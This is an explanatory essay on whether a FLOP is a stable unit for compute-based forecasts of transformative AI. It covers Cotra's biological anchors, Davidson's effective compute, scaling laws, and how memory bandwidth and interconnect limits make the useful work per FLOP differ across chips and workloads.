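# Is a FLOP the same everywhere? Hardware, architecture and compute-based AI forecasts

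## What a FLOP measures and how AI forecasts use it

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Training a large AI system takes an enormous number of these operations. Some forecasters estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a system with a given level of ability, then work out the year in which a developer could afford that many. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution.

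The method works only if one FLOP is worth about as much as another. Critics doubt this because the worth of an operation depends on how fast the chip can fetch its data, how many digits each number has and how well the algorithm suits the machine.

### Work, speed and the parts of a computer

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on hardware and AI forecasting, compares FLOP to the length of a journey, which is not enough to work out how long the journey will take because that also depends on the vehicle. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Many authors write "FLOPs" for both quantities, so readers have to work out from context which one is meant.

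The same essays divide a computer into three parts: logic, memory and interconnect. Logic, or the arithmetic units, performs the operations, and a FLOP count describes only this work. Memory holds the numbers before and after the operations. Interconnect carries numbers between logic and memory and, in a large system, from chip to chip. If it delivers numbers too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle, and making them faster does not speed up the computation. Hardware engineers routinely account for this. For example, Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide to the company's own AI chips, directs users to estimate an algorithm's speed from its compute, communication and memory limits together.

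The count also leaves out precision, the number of bits that represent each number. A 32-bit number takes up four bytes and a 16-bit number two, so the shorter format halves the data a chip must store and move, but rounds more coarsely. A single training run commonly mixes formats. In the worked example of *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, the 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) of Meta's LLaMA 3-70B occupy about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The running statistics that the training procedure keeps for each parameter are 32-bit numbers and occupy another 560 gigabytes.

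### Why neural networks are mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network stores its parameters in large tables called matrices. To process an input, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. Doing this for many inputs at once amounts to multiplying one matrix by another. Matrix multiplication is unusual in that larger matrices require more arithmetic for each number read. Multiplying two square matrices with 1,000 rows each takes two billion FLOP and reads two million numbers, or 1,000 operations per number. With 10,000 rows, the ratio rises to 10,000. Larger matrices therefore give the chip's arithmetic units more work for each byte moved, a ratio of FLOP to bytes that engineers call arithmetic intensity. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as a large part of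 the reason researchers use architectures built from matrix multiplication.

It also makes the FLOP easy to count. On the forward pass, when the network produces its output, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word). That makes 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. For each matrix the backward pass performs two more multiplications of the same size: one finds how the error depends on the parameters, the other how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need for their own corrections. That adds 4 FLOP, and the total gives the standard rule:

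training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI's study of how language models improve with size. University courses still teach it (e.g. Farhadi and Pratt's 2026 lectures).

Suppose a developer trains a model the size of LLaMA 3-70B on 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* sets this total equal to the hardware's actual throughput multiplied by time. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the run lasts about 12 days. If waiting for data halves that rate, the run lasts about 24 days and uses twice as much hardware time, but the FLOP count doesn't change.

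The 6 is an approximation for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks, typically two, so only the active parameters count. The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. For a typical design, according to How To Scale Your Model, attention adds a fraction T/8D to the total, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model. At a width of 8,192, that fraction is an eighth for texts of 8,192 tokens, and attention takes more operations than everything else only for texts longer than about 65,000 tokens. The rule also omits recomputation. Saving every intermediate result of a 64-layer model of that width would take about 84 terabytes for a batch of four million tokens, so developers discard many of the results and have the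 chips calculate them again.

Such conventions matter little for a single estimate but more for an extrapolation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training data with several FLOP formulas that differed in whether they counted attention and the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The fitted exponent, which describes how fast error falls as compute grows, ranged from 0.065 to 0.074. Taken at face value, halving the reducible part of the error would take about 43,000 times as much compute at the lower exponent and 12,000 times at the higher one. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the fitted floor on the error also changes with the formula. The three- to fourfold difference between them is still small compared with the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast.

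### From a FLOP requirement to a date

Cotra asks when a developer will be able to afford to train one transformative model. The forecast combines a probability distribution for the FLOP that training would take with 2020 architectures and algorithms, and a projection of how many FLOP developers will be able to buy.

Her main route to the requirement starts from the human brain. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure that draws on Joe Carlsmith's work, which Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* presents. She multiplies by ten because neural networks in 2020 seemed less refined than brains, and arrives at 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model handles as much data as a person does in a second. Existing networks suggest a ratio of roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which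 implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training cost then follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

where F is FLOP per subjective second and P the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the model. With α at about 0.8, a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times the examples. H is the effective horizon: how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word might need a second. Learning to run a research project might need years. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty, and it moves her median from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

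Three of her six hypotheses, or anchors, use this formula with different horizons. A fourth uses the formula but takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. The other two instead use the amount of computation in one human childhood and early adulthood, or in all of animal evolution. Each weight below is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the least compute that would suffice. The medians come from a summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

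| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime (32 years) | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

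In these distributions, Cotra gives almost no probability to values below 10²³ FLOP, about the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and discounts values up to 10²⁷. She reasons that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution still spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

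Cotra uses three trends to convert the distribution into dates. According to Epoch AI's account, Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. The chance that training is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount of compute a developer can buy. That chance passes 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050.

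In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky states the assumption behind compute-based forecasts: computing power is the bottleneck, and whoever can pay for enough of it will probably get the rest right.

### Effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, keeps Cotra's unit and her distribution of requirements. He moves algorithmic progress to the other side of the ledger. In Cotra's model better algorithms shrink the requirement, whereas Davidson leaves the requirement fixed in 2020 FLOP and lets better algorithms enlarge the supply:

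effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If $1 billion buys 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a developer who spends that much has 10²⁸ effective FLOP, which is the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. The two accounting methods give the same result. But Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work is 2043, while he attributes a date of 2053 to Cotra's model, because he allows for higher spending and for AI that speeds up AI research.

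The definition puts every improvement in ideas on a single scale. Davidson accepts the resulting restriction that, in his framework, AI advances only by improving and enlarging current approaches, never by replacing them with a new kind. A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that the scale has held up well so far but that the forecast growth rates were wrong. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. On Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0. Most of the error was in the algorithmic term, which converts FLOP of different years into each other.

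### Three conversions and three kinds of error

These calculations work only if a FLOP means the same thing in every quantity, which requires three conversions. The first is between chips. The trend in FLOP per dollar spans generations of hardware with different memory, interconnects and precision, and neither Cotra's formula nor Davidson's has a term for these differences. The second is between architectures. Cotra's ratios and scaling relation come from the networks of 2020, and the software multiplier has to represent all later designs. The third is between brains and chips. Cotra argues explicitly for her estimate of the brain's computation, but once it is expressed in FLOP, the later steps use it like any other number of operations on a chip.

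Each conversion needs a conversion factor, the number of FLOP in one setting that do the work of one FLOP in a reference setting. FLOP are fungible between two settings if that factor is known and stable. If a job always takes 1.25 times as many FLOP on chip A as on chip B, a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP on B becomes 1.25 × 10³⁰ on A, and the difference is as harmless as that between miles and kilometres. But if the factor is 1.25 for one model and 5 for the next, a forecaster who does not know which model is coming can only guess the factor.

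The error in a guess may be random noise, as likely to be too high as too low. If each of the three conversions is typically off by a factor of three, independently of the others, the combined error is typically a factor of about seven. Such errors make the forecast less precise but don't shift it towards an earlier or later date.

Bias is error in one direction. If three independent factors each lead a forecast to understate the compute requirement by a factor of three, together they understate it by a factor of 27, and widening the distribution does not correct its centre. Bias can also change over time. If the useful work per FLOP fell by 10% a year as arithmetic units improved faster than memory, then after ten years a FLOP would do 35% of the work it once did, and a job that once took 10³⁰ FLOP would take 2.9 × 10³⁰.

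If the number of FLOP a system needs depends on the chip it is designed for, the requirement has no single value. Suppose there are two designs for the same system. The first needs 10³⁰ FLOP and runs on chips that supply 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so it costs $1 trillion. The second needs 10³¹ FLOP but suits a specialised chip that supplies 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, so it costs $100 billion. A forecaster who looks for the smallest requirement picks 10³⁰, which belongs to the more expensive design. Dividing that by the best available price gives $10 billion, which is too little to pay for either design. A forecaster who knew both designs could price each one separately, but nobody knows all the possible designs for a system that may be decades away.

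## The case for counting requirements in FLOP

Forecasters who count in FLOP know that a computer also needs memory and interconnect, but they defend FLOP as the best single unit available. The obvious alternative in 2020 was the number of parameters. Cotra began with computation instead because it seemed to her more "fundamental" and easier to compare across architectures, and even between neural networks and conventional programs.

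In a simple network where each layer feeds the next, doubling the operations per forward pass doubles the parameters. Convolutional networks, a design common in image processing, apply the same parameters at many points of an image and so perform more operations per parameter. The ratio of operations to parameters stays roughly constant as models of one family grow, but across typical families it ranges from about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. Mixture-of-experts models such as Google's GShard fall below this range, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was above it because it did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters.

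Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how much work a system does, but this doesn't show that FLOP reliably indicate what the system can do. FLOP are also a less universal measure of work than Cotra suggests. A chess program, for example, mostly compares whole numbers and follows branches, so its work has to be converted into FLOP.

Cotra also still needs parameters, because her formula uses them to set the number of training examples. She assumes 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react. At 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass, a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s could then have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. With α at 0.8, training the largest of these takes about 1,600 times as many FLOP as training the smallest. Starting from FLOP moves the uncertainty about architecture to a later step of the calculation,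 where it is still large.

### Carlsmith's idealized computer

Cotra uses a brain estimate from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which treats operations, memory and data movement as separate dimensions of computational power and estimates only the operations. To isolate them, Carlsmith explicitly assumes that the computer has enough of everything else to use all its FLOP/s without significant overheads.

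However, he rules out extreme abundance. With unlimited memory, a program could store the right answer to every possible input in a table and look it up with hardly any arithmetic, so the FLOP requirement would fall to almost nothing.

This idealization lets Carlsmith ask how much arithmetic a task takes without choosing a chip. A computer has to perform the operations however good its memory and links are, so the question is worth asking separately. But he warns that the answer supports no conclusions about a particular computer. A machine with the estimated FLOP/s may have too little memory to run the program. A slower machine may succeed, because Carlsmith looks for an amount that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. He adds that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

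One of Carlsmith's examples shows that arithmetic is hard to separate from memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of the simulated synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the anatomy of the simulated brain at every time step, which replaced storage with extra arithmetic. The same simulation therefore takes fewer FLOP on a machine with more memory. Carlsmith acknowledges in a note that such trade-offs may complicate matters. If they are large, specifying "enough memory" doesn't determine a single FLOP figure.

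The idealization also affects the price. Suppose memory and links make up half the cost of a standard system, and a transformative model needs twice as much of both for each FLOP. A suitable system would then cost 1.5 times as much per FLOP. A forecaster who applied the standard price per FLOP to a requirement like Carlsmith's would understate the cost by a third.

### What scaling laws show

Scaling laws relate a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, to the resources used in training. They are the main evidence that FLOP measure something relevant to ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is

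loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Since training takes about 6ND FLOP, a developer with a fixed budget C can afford a larger model only by training it on fewer tokens. With the best division between the two, the loss above the floor is proportional to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.3, that power is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss. Parameters and tokens no longer appear separately, so training FLOP alone predict the loss.

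This result assumes that developers divide the budget well and tune their hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, that they choose before training). Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear, and with 256 it was accurate. Tuning became easier as models grew, which helps forecasters because they care mostly about large runs. The share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

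Researchers can also use scaling laws to measure the conversion factor between architectures. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, follow approximate power laws in compute, and uses their curve as the reference for other kinds of model. If two architectures have the same exponent, the ratio of the FLOP they need for equal loss is the same at every scale, so their FLOP can be converted at a fixed rate. If the exponents differ, the ratio changes with scale, and a value measured on small models would be wrong for large ones. With exponents of 0.050 and 0.055, for instance, the ratio changes by a factor of about 3.5 over a millionfold increase in compute.

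Using more compute also requires more data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula in which a limited dataset sets a critical model size. Beyond that size, the best achievable loss gets worse, even with infinite compute. A developer short of data could therefore have the required FLOP and still not get the expected model.

### From loss to ability

A forecast of transformative AI is about what a system can do, and loss is only a proxy for that. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested whether training FLOP predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

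−log(accuracy) = A/Cᵅ

with separate constants for each of 12 benchmarks. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems.

This is good evidence for counting in FLOP under controlled conditions. All the models had the same basic architecture and were trained on one of two fixed data mixtures. The extrapolation covered less than one order of magnitude. Cotra's short-horizon anchor, at 10³² FLOP, is more than two billion times the largest run in the study.

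Results are less regular when the conditions vary. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear relation between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Lourie and colleagues likewise report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others. They cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they learned from the same data, so differences in training data may be part of the explanation. Forecasters can't assume that training data will stay the same across decades of AI development.

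Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculating compute as 6ND. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Even with release date and developer accounted for, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as many FLOP as one at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, because the top models' training compute had grown about 5,000-fold, enough to outweigh large differences in efficiency.

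The 41-fold spread is mostly noise for a forecaster interested in the average model, but it matters for Cotra's anchors, which estimate the least compute that would suffice and so depend on the most efficient models. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a fixed, fairly low score shrank 50-fold over the period. A requirement estimated from average models would therefore be too high.

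The capability gained per FLOP can also vary within a single training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that reasoning training, which follows the initial training on text, converts compute into capability at a different rate. A combined total doesn't show how much compute the developer used for each stage.

### Why cost might follow the FLOP count

Scaling laws connect FLOP with ability, but a forecast also needs FLOP to track cost. One reason to think they do is that training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which have high arithmetic intensity, meaning they perform many FLOP for each byte they read from memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a forward pass performs one FLOP per byte of parameters read if it processes a single token, and 1,000 if it processes 1,000 tokens. When this ratio is high enough to keep the arithmetic units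 busy, doubling the FLOP roughly doubles the time and cost.

This is much less true when a model generates text, because each new token depends on the last. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP captured only part of the growth in inference capacity.

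Transformative AI might also have to generate long sequences of actions during training. Cotra expects that a model trained on very long-horizon tasks would need to run thousands of forward passes per second, because training at human speed would take too long. Running more copies doesn't solve this if each action depends on the one before. The speed of memory and of the links between chips could then determine whether training finishes in time, even though the FLOP total is the same.

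The other reason is economic, since a system's owner has paid for its arithmetic units even when, as Carlsmith warns, a lack of storage or bandwidth leaves them idle. Suppose the arithmetic units in a $100 million system are idle half the time, and another $10 million of memory and links would reduce that to a quarter of the time. The owner would get 50% more work for 10% more money. Buyers have an incentive to make such improvements, and chip designers to offer them, so systems should normally have roughly the memory and interconnect that their arithmetic units need.

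But this incentive can't keep data movement cheap. Suppose a balanced system costs $50 million for arithmetic and $50 million for memory and links, and arithmetic then becomes ten times cheaper while the rest stays the same price. An equally fast system now costs $55 million, so useful FLOP per dollar rise only 1.8-fold. Some buyers may sensibly let their arithmetic units sit idle more often, because extra arithmetic costs so little. Forecasters who extrapolate from chips' peak FLOP per dollar will therefore expect affordable training too early.

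Chip designers also balance their products for existing workloads. A chip that suits today's language models may be poorly balanced for a future system, and designing a better one takes years. The fraction of peak speed that chips reach in current training runs is therefore evidence only about current models.

### What outsiders can count

FLOP are also relatively easy to estimate from public information. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One counts operations using the model's architecture and amount of training data, and the other uses its hardware and training time. The hardware method requires assuming a utilization rate, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. If the chips in the 12-day run described earlier have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, assuming 40% utilization gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the same total as counting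 operations, while assuming 30% gives 3.1 × 10²⁴. For its database of models, Epoch AI prefers to count operations because the hardware method usually requires more assumptions.

An outsider would find it much harder to work out how many bytes the chips moved. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP on any chip. But if the chip's fast memory can hold only small blocks of each matrix, the chip has to fetch the same numbers repeatedly. With blocks of 100 rows and columns, it reads about 2 × 10¹⁰ numbers, and with blocks of 1,000 it reads a tenth as many. The number of bytes moved therefore depends on details of the chip and the program, and developers rarely publish those details in full.

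*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also cites ease of measurement as a reason to base regulation on training compute. It adds that compute is directly related to capability for a given architecture and training algorithm. Both may change over the period of a long-range forecast.

The public information is also becoming less complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that FLOP data are limited for closed models, especially recent ones. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lacked compute estimates. If the missing models are unusually efficient, a trend fitted to the rest will overstate how much compute a given ability requires.

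### Bounding a date

Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a source of rough limits rather than precise estimates. He agrees that the method treats AI as the product of brute-force trial and error and compute as the only major obstacle, and he thinks neither assumption is likely to be right. He gives transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, but he could sympathise with anyone who said 25% or 75% for 2060. If a FLOP turned out to be a third as useful as expected, estimates this loose would hardly change.

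His argument for the later dates is that by then developers could afford enormous training runs and would have had decades to solve other problems. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quotes Cotra's version of the argument: once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well take it or find a cheaper one. The estimate is then a soft upper bound on the date.

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose criticism Karnofsky is answering, objects that the compute-heavy route may not work at all. He expected a scaled-up version of the GPT architecture to level off at about the ability of a then-hypothetical GPT-4. Karnofsky replies that something not too far from that architecture would probably succeed. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was right about scaling, though her date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky's narrower claim about the GPT architecture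 remains unsettled, because developers have since changed how they train models, for example by adding reasoning training.

Random error harms a bound less than error in one direction does. If memory limits make future FLOP less useful, the expensive route will become affordable later than Cotra calculated, and the upper bound will be too early. A cheaper design for a specialised chip would not invalidate that bound, but it would weaken Karnofsky's case against a probability above 50% by 2036, which partly depends on the cost of long-horizon training. Cotra uses her results as a rough central estimate of the date, and a bias in either direction would shift that estimate.

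## The case that moving data matters more than arithmetic

Carlsmith's idealized computer always has enough memory and links to keep its arithmetic units busy. Real machines often don't, and many computer architects think moving data is the main limit on modern AI. If they are right, two jobs with the same FLOP count can differ widely in cost, and arithmetic can get cheaper for years without making some jobs much cheaper.

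### The roofline model

Engineers usually analyse this limit with the roofline model, which Samuel Williams and colleagues published in 2009. Suppose a program performs W FLOP and moves Q bytes between memory and the arithmetic units. A chip with a peak speed of P FLOP/s needs at least W/P seconds for the arithmetic. If its memory bandwidth is B bytes per second, it needs at least Q/B seconds for the transfers. The chip can do both at once, so the program takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Dividing W by that time gives the highest speed the program can reach:

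attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of P and I × B

Here I is the arithmetic intensity, W/Q. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upwards until it reaches the chip's peak speed at an intensity of P/B, then runs flat. Below that intensity, a program is memory-bound, so more bandwidth speeds it up but faster arithmetic doesn't. Above it, the program is compute-bound and the reverse is true.

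The result is an upper limit because real programs lose time starting each operation, and their transfers and arithmetic don't overlap perfectly. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses arithmetic intensity to explain why language models run slowly. In calculating intensity, the paper assumes that a chip can hold both matrices of a multiplication in its fast local memory. With less local memory, the intensity is lower.

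### Generating text on one chip

NVIDIA gives its H100, an AI chip from 2022, a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second and 80 gigabytes of memory. That peak speed applies only to matrices with many zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. Without this "sparsity", the peak is half as high, about 990 trillion FLOP/s, according to an early datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024). This puts the corner of the roofline at about 295 FLOP per byte.

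A model with 30 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. The fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic units is far too small to hold the parameters, so the chip has to read all 60 gigabytes again for every token it generates. At 2 FLOP per parameter, it performs 60 billion FLOP per token, or one FLOP per byte read. On an H100, the reading takes 17.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds. The H100 therefore generates at most 56 tokens per second for a single user, running at 0.34% of its peak speed.

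The same chip can process a prompt much faster, because all the tokens are available from the start and the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to every token. For a 1,000-token prompt, the intensity is about 1,000 FLOP per byte, well above the corner, and the chip can process the prompt in about 0.06 seconds. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 18 seconds. The two jobs use the same model, precision and number of FLOP, but a FLOP in the answer takes almost 300 times as much chip time.

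Gholami and colleagues compared BERT-Base, which reads a whole text at once, with GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, on an Intel CPU. The two models have nearly the same architecture and need nearly the same number of FLOP for a text of a given length. GPT-2 took much longer at every length tested because it moved far more data. The researchers ran one text at a time, which is the worst case for GPT-2, and acknowledge that the result may not hold when a system serves many users.

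The difference also matters when a model has to generate long sequences of actions during training. A FLOP spent generating them may cost far more than a FLOP spent learning from existing text.

### Why more users help only up to a point

Operators can recover much of the lost speed by batching, which means generating text for many users together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token. With 32 users, the model in the example performs 32 FLOP per byte, and total output rises from 56 to about 1,800 tokens per second, while each user still receives 56. If the chip had to read only parameters, 295 users would be enough to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

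But the chip must also read each user's stored context. To avoid repeating work in attention, the model saves two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called its key and its value. The size of this key-value cache is proportional to the combined length of the input and output (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Users with different conversations have different caches, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chip must read for each user.

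Suppose the cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 2 gigabytes. The parameters leave 20 gigabytes of the H100's memory free, enough for ten users. To generate one more token for each user, the H100 reads 80 gigabytes and performs 600 billion FLOP on the parameters. At that ratio, 7.5 FLOP per byte, it runs at 2.5% of its peak speed.

An operator could split the model over several chips to make room for more users. With b users, the intensity is then

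60b / (60 + 2b)

which approaches 30 FLOP per byte as b grows, about a tenth of what the H100 needs. At 80,000 tokens per conversation, each cache takes 20 gigabytes and the limit drops to 3. (Arithmetic on the cache itself, which the formula leaves out, adds a few FLOP per byte in ordinary designs.) Conversations are also getting longer. Ma and Patterson point to models that accept more input and to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer.

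Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic per token but often make it harder to use a chip fully. Ma and Patterson give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 blocks called experts. If each token goes to eight of them, a batch of 295 tokens gives each expert about nine tokens on average, so the chip performs about nine FLOP for each byte of expert parameters. In a dense model, the same batch would keep the arithmetic units busy. A forecaster who counts only the active parameters accounts for the reduction in arithmetic but misses the extra demand on memory.

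Splitting a model across chips also introduces delays. Suppose the chips exchange results 120 times for each token, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds however little data it carries. The exchanges then take 0.6 milliseconds per token. For the 30-billion-parameter model, reading the parameters takes 2.2 milliseconds on eight H100s and 0.28 milliseconds on 64, so on the larger system the exchanges take about twice as long as the reading. Ma and Patterson conclude that delay matters more than bandwidth for the small, frequent messages of text generation. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a survey of research priorities for the coming decade, describes delay, bandwidth and coordination between chips as dominant once a model runs across many of them.

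### Measured running times

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) concluded in *TPU v4* that peak FLOP/s don't predict real performance. They compared Google's TPU v4 chip with its rivals on MLPerf, a set of standard training tasks for which manufacturers publish their times. A system of 256 TPU v4 chips trained BERT about 4.3 times as fast as 256 of Graphcore's IPU Bow chips, and trained the image classifier ResNet about 4.5 times as fast. The TPU v4's peak speed is only 1.10 times the IPU's (275 trillion FLOP/s against 250 trillion), so it trained these two models about four times as fast per FLOP/s of peak speed.

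The IPU has about 900 megabytes of memory on the chip and no high-bandwidth memory beside it, whereas the TPU v4 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. This difference in memory may explain much of the gap, but the comparison can't separate it from differences in processors, links and software. Jouppi and colleagues work for Google, which designed the winning chip. Each manufacturer tuned its own entry, and the TPU v4 times at this size come from an earlier round of the benchmark than the IPU times.

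Their comparison with NVIDIA's A100 shows a smaller discrepancy. The A100's peak speed is 1.13 times that of the TPU v4, but with about the same number of chips, the TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast on BERT and 1.67 times as fast on ResNet. By datasheet speeds, a TPU v4 FLOP was worth 1.3 A100 FLOP on BERT and 1.9 on ResNet. Part of the BERT discrepancy is due to the A100's clock rate. NVIDIA's peak assumes 1,410 megahertz, but the A100 averaged 1,280 during Google's BERT run because its software limited power use. At that rate, its peak is only 3% higher than the TPU v4's.

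The conversion factor between the A100 and the TPU v4 thus ranges from 1.3 to 1.9, depending on the model. For a forecaster who doesn't know what kind of model is coming, that adds only modest noise. The fourfold gap with the IPU is more serious, although a buyer who had seen the benchmark could have bought a different chip.

Google also varied the memory of the TPU v4 while keeping its arithmetic units the same. The chip has 128 megabytes of extra on-chip memory that engineers can switch off. Switching it on made Google's production workloads 1.2 times as fast overall and doubled the speed of one recurrent network, a type of model that processes a sequence step by step. That network gained a lot from keeping its data on the chip because it had few parameters and worked on small batches.

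Recommendation models depend on memory even more. They look up entries in tables that can total several terabytes and do little arithmetic on each entry. When Google's engineers moved one model's tables from the TPUs' own memory to the host computers' memory, performance fell by a factor of five to seven. Recommendation models and similar simple networks made up 24% of Google's TPU v4 training in October 2022, although forecasters saw them as a niche.

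A program with fewer FLOP sometimes takes longer to run. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) timed several versions of ResNet-50 on an A100 with batches of 128 images. In one version, they replaced each large matrix with two thinner ones, which reduced the FLOP count significantly but increased the running time. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix requires a million multiplications per input, while a 1,000 by 250 matrix and a 250 by 1,000 matrix together require half a million. But with two matrices, the chip has to start two operations instead of one, and to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back.

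Another version left out batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers. This barely changed the FLOP count but made the network much faster. The experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues shows that ranking programs by FLOP can put them in the wrong order of speed. The total size of each operation's inputs and outputs gave roughly the right order, though it was still too inaccurate to replace timing. A developer can't use the experiment to choose between versions, because it did not hold accuracy constant.

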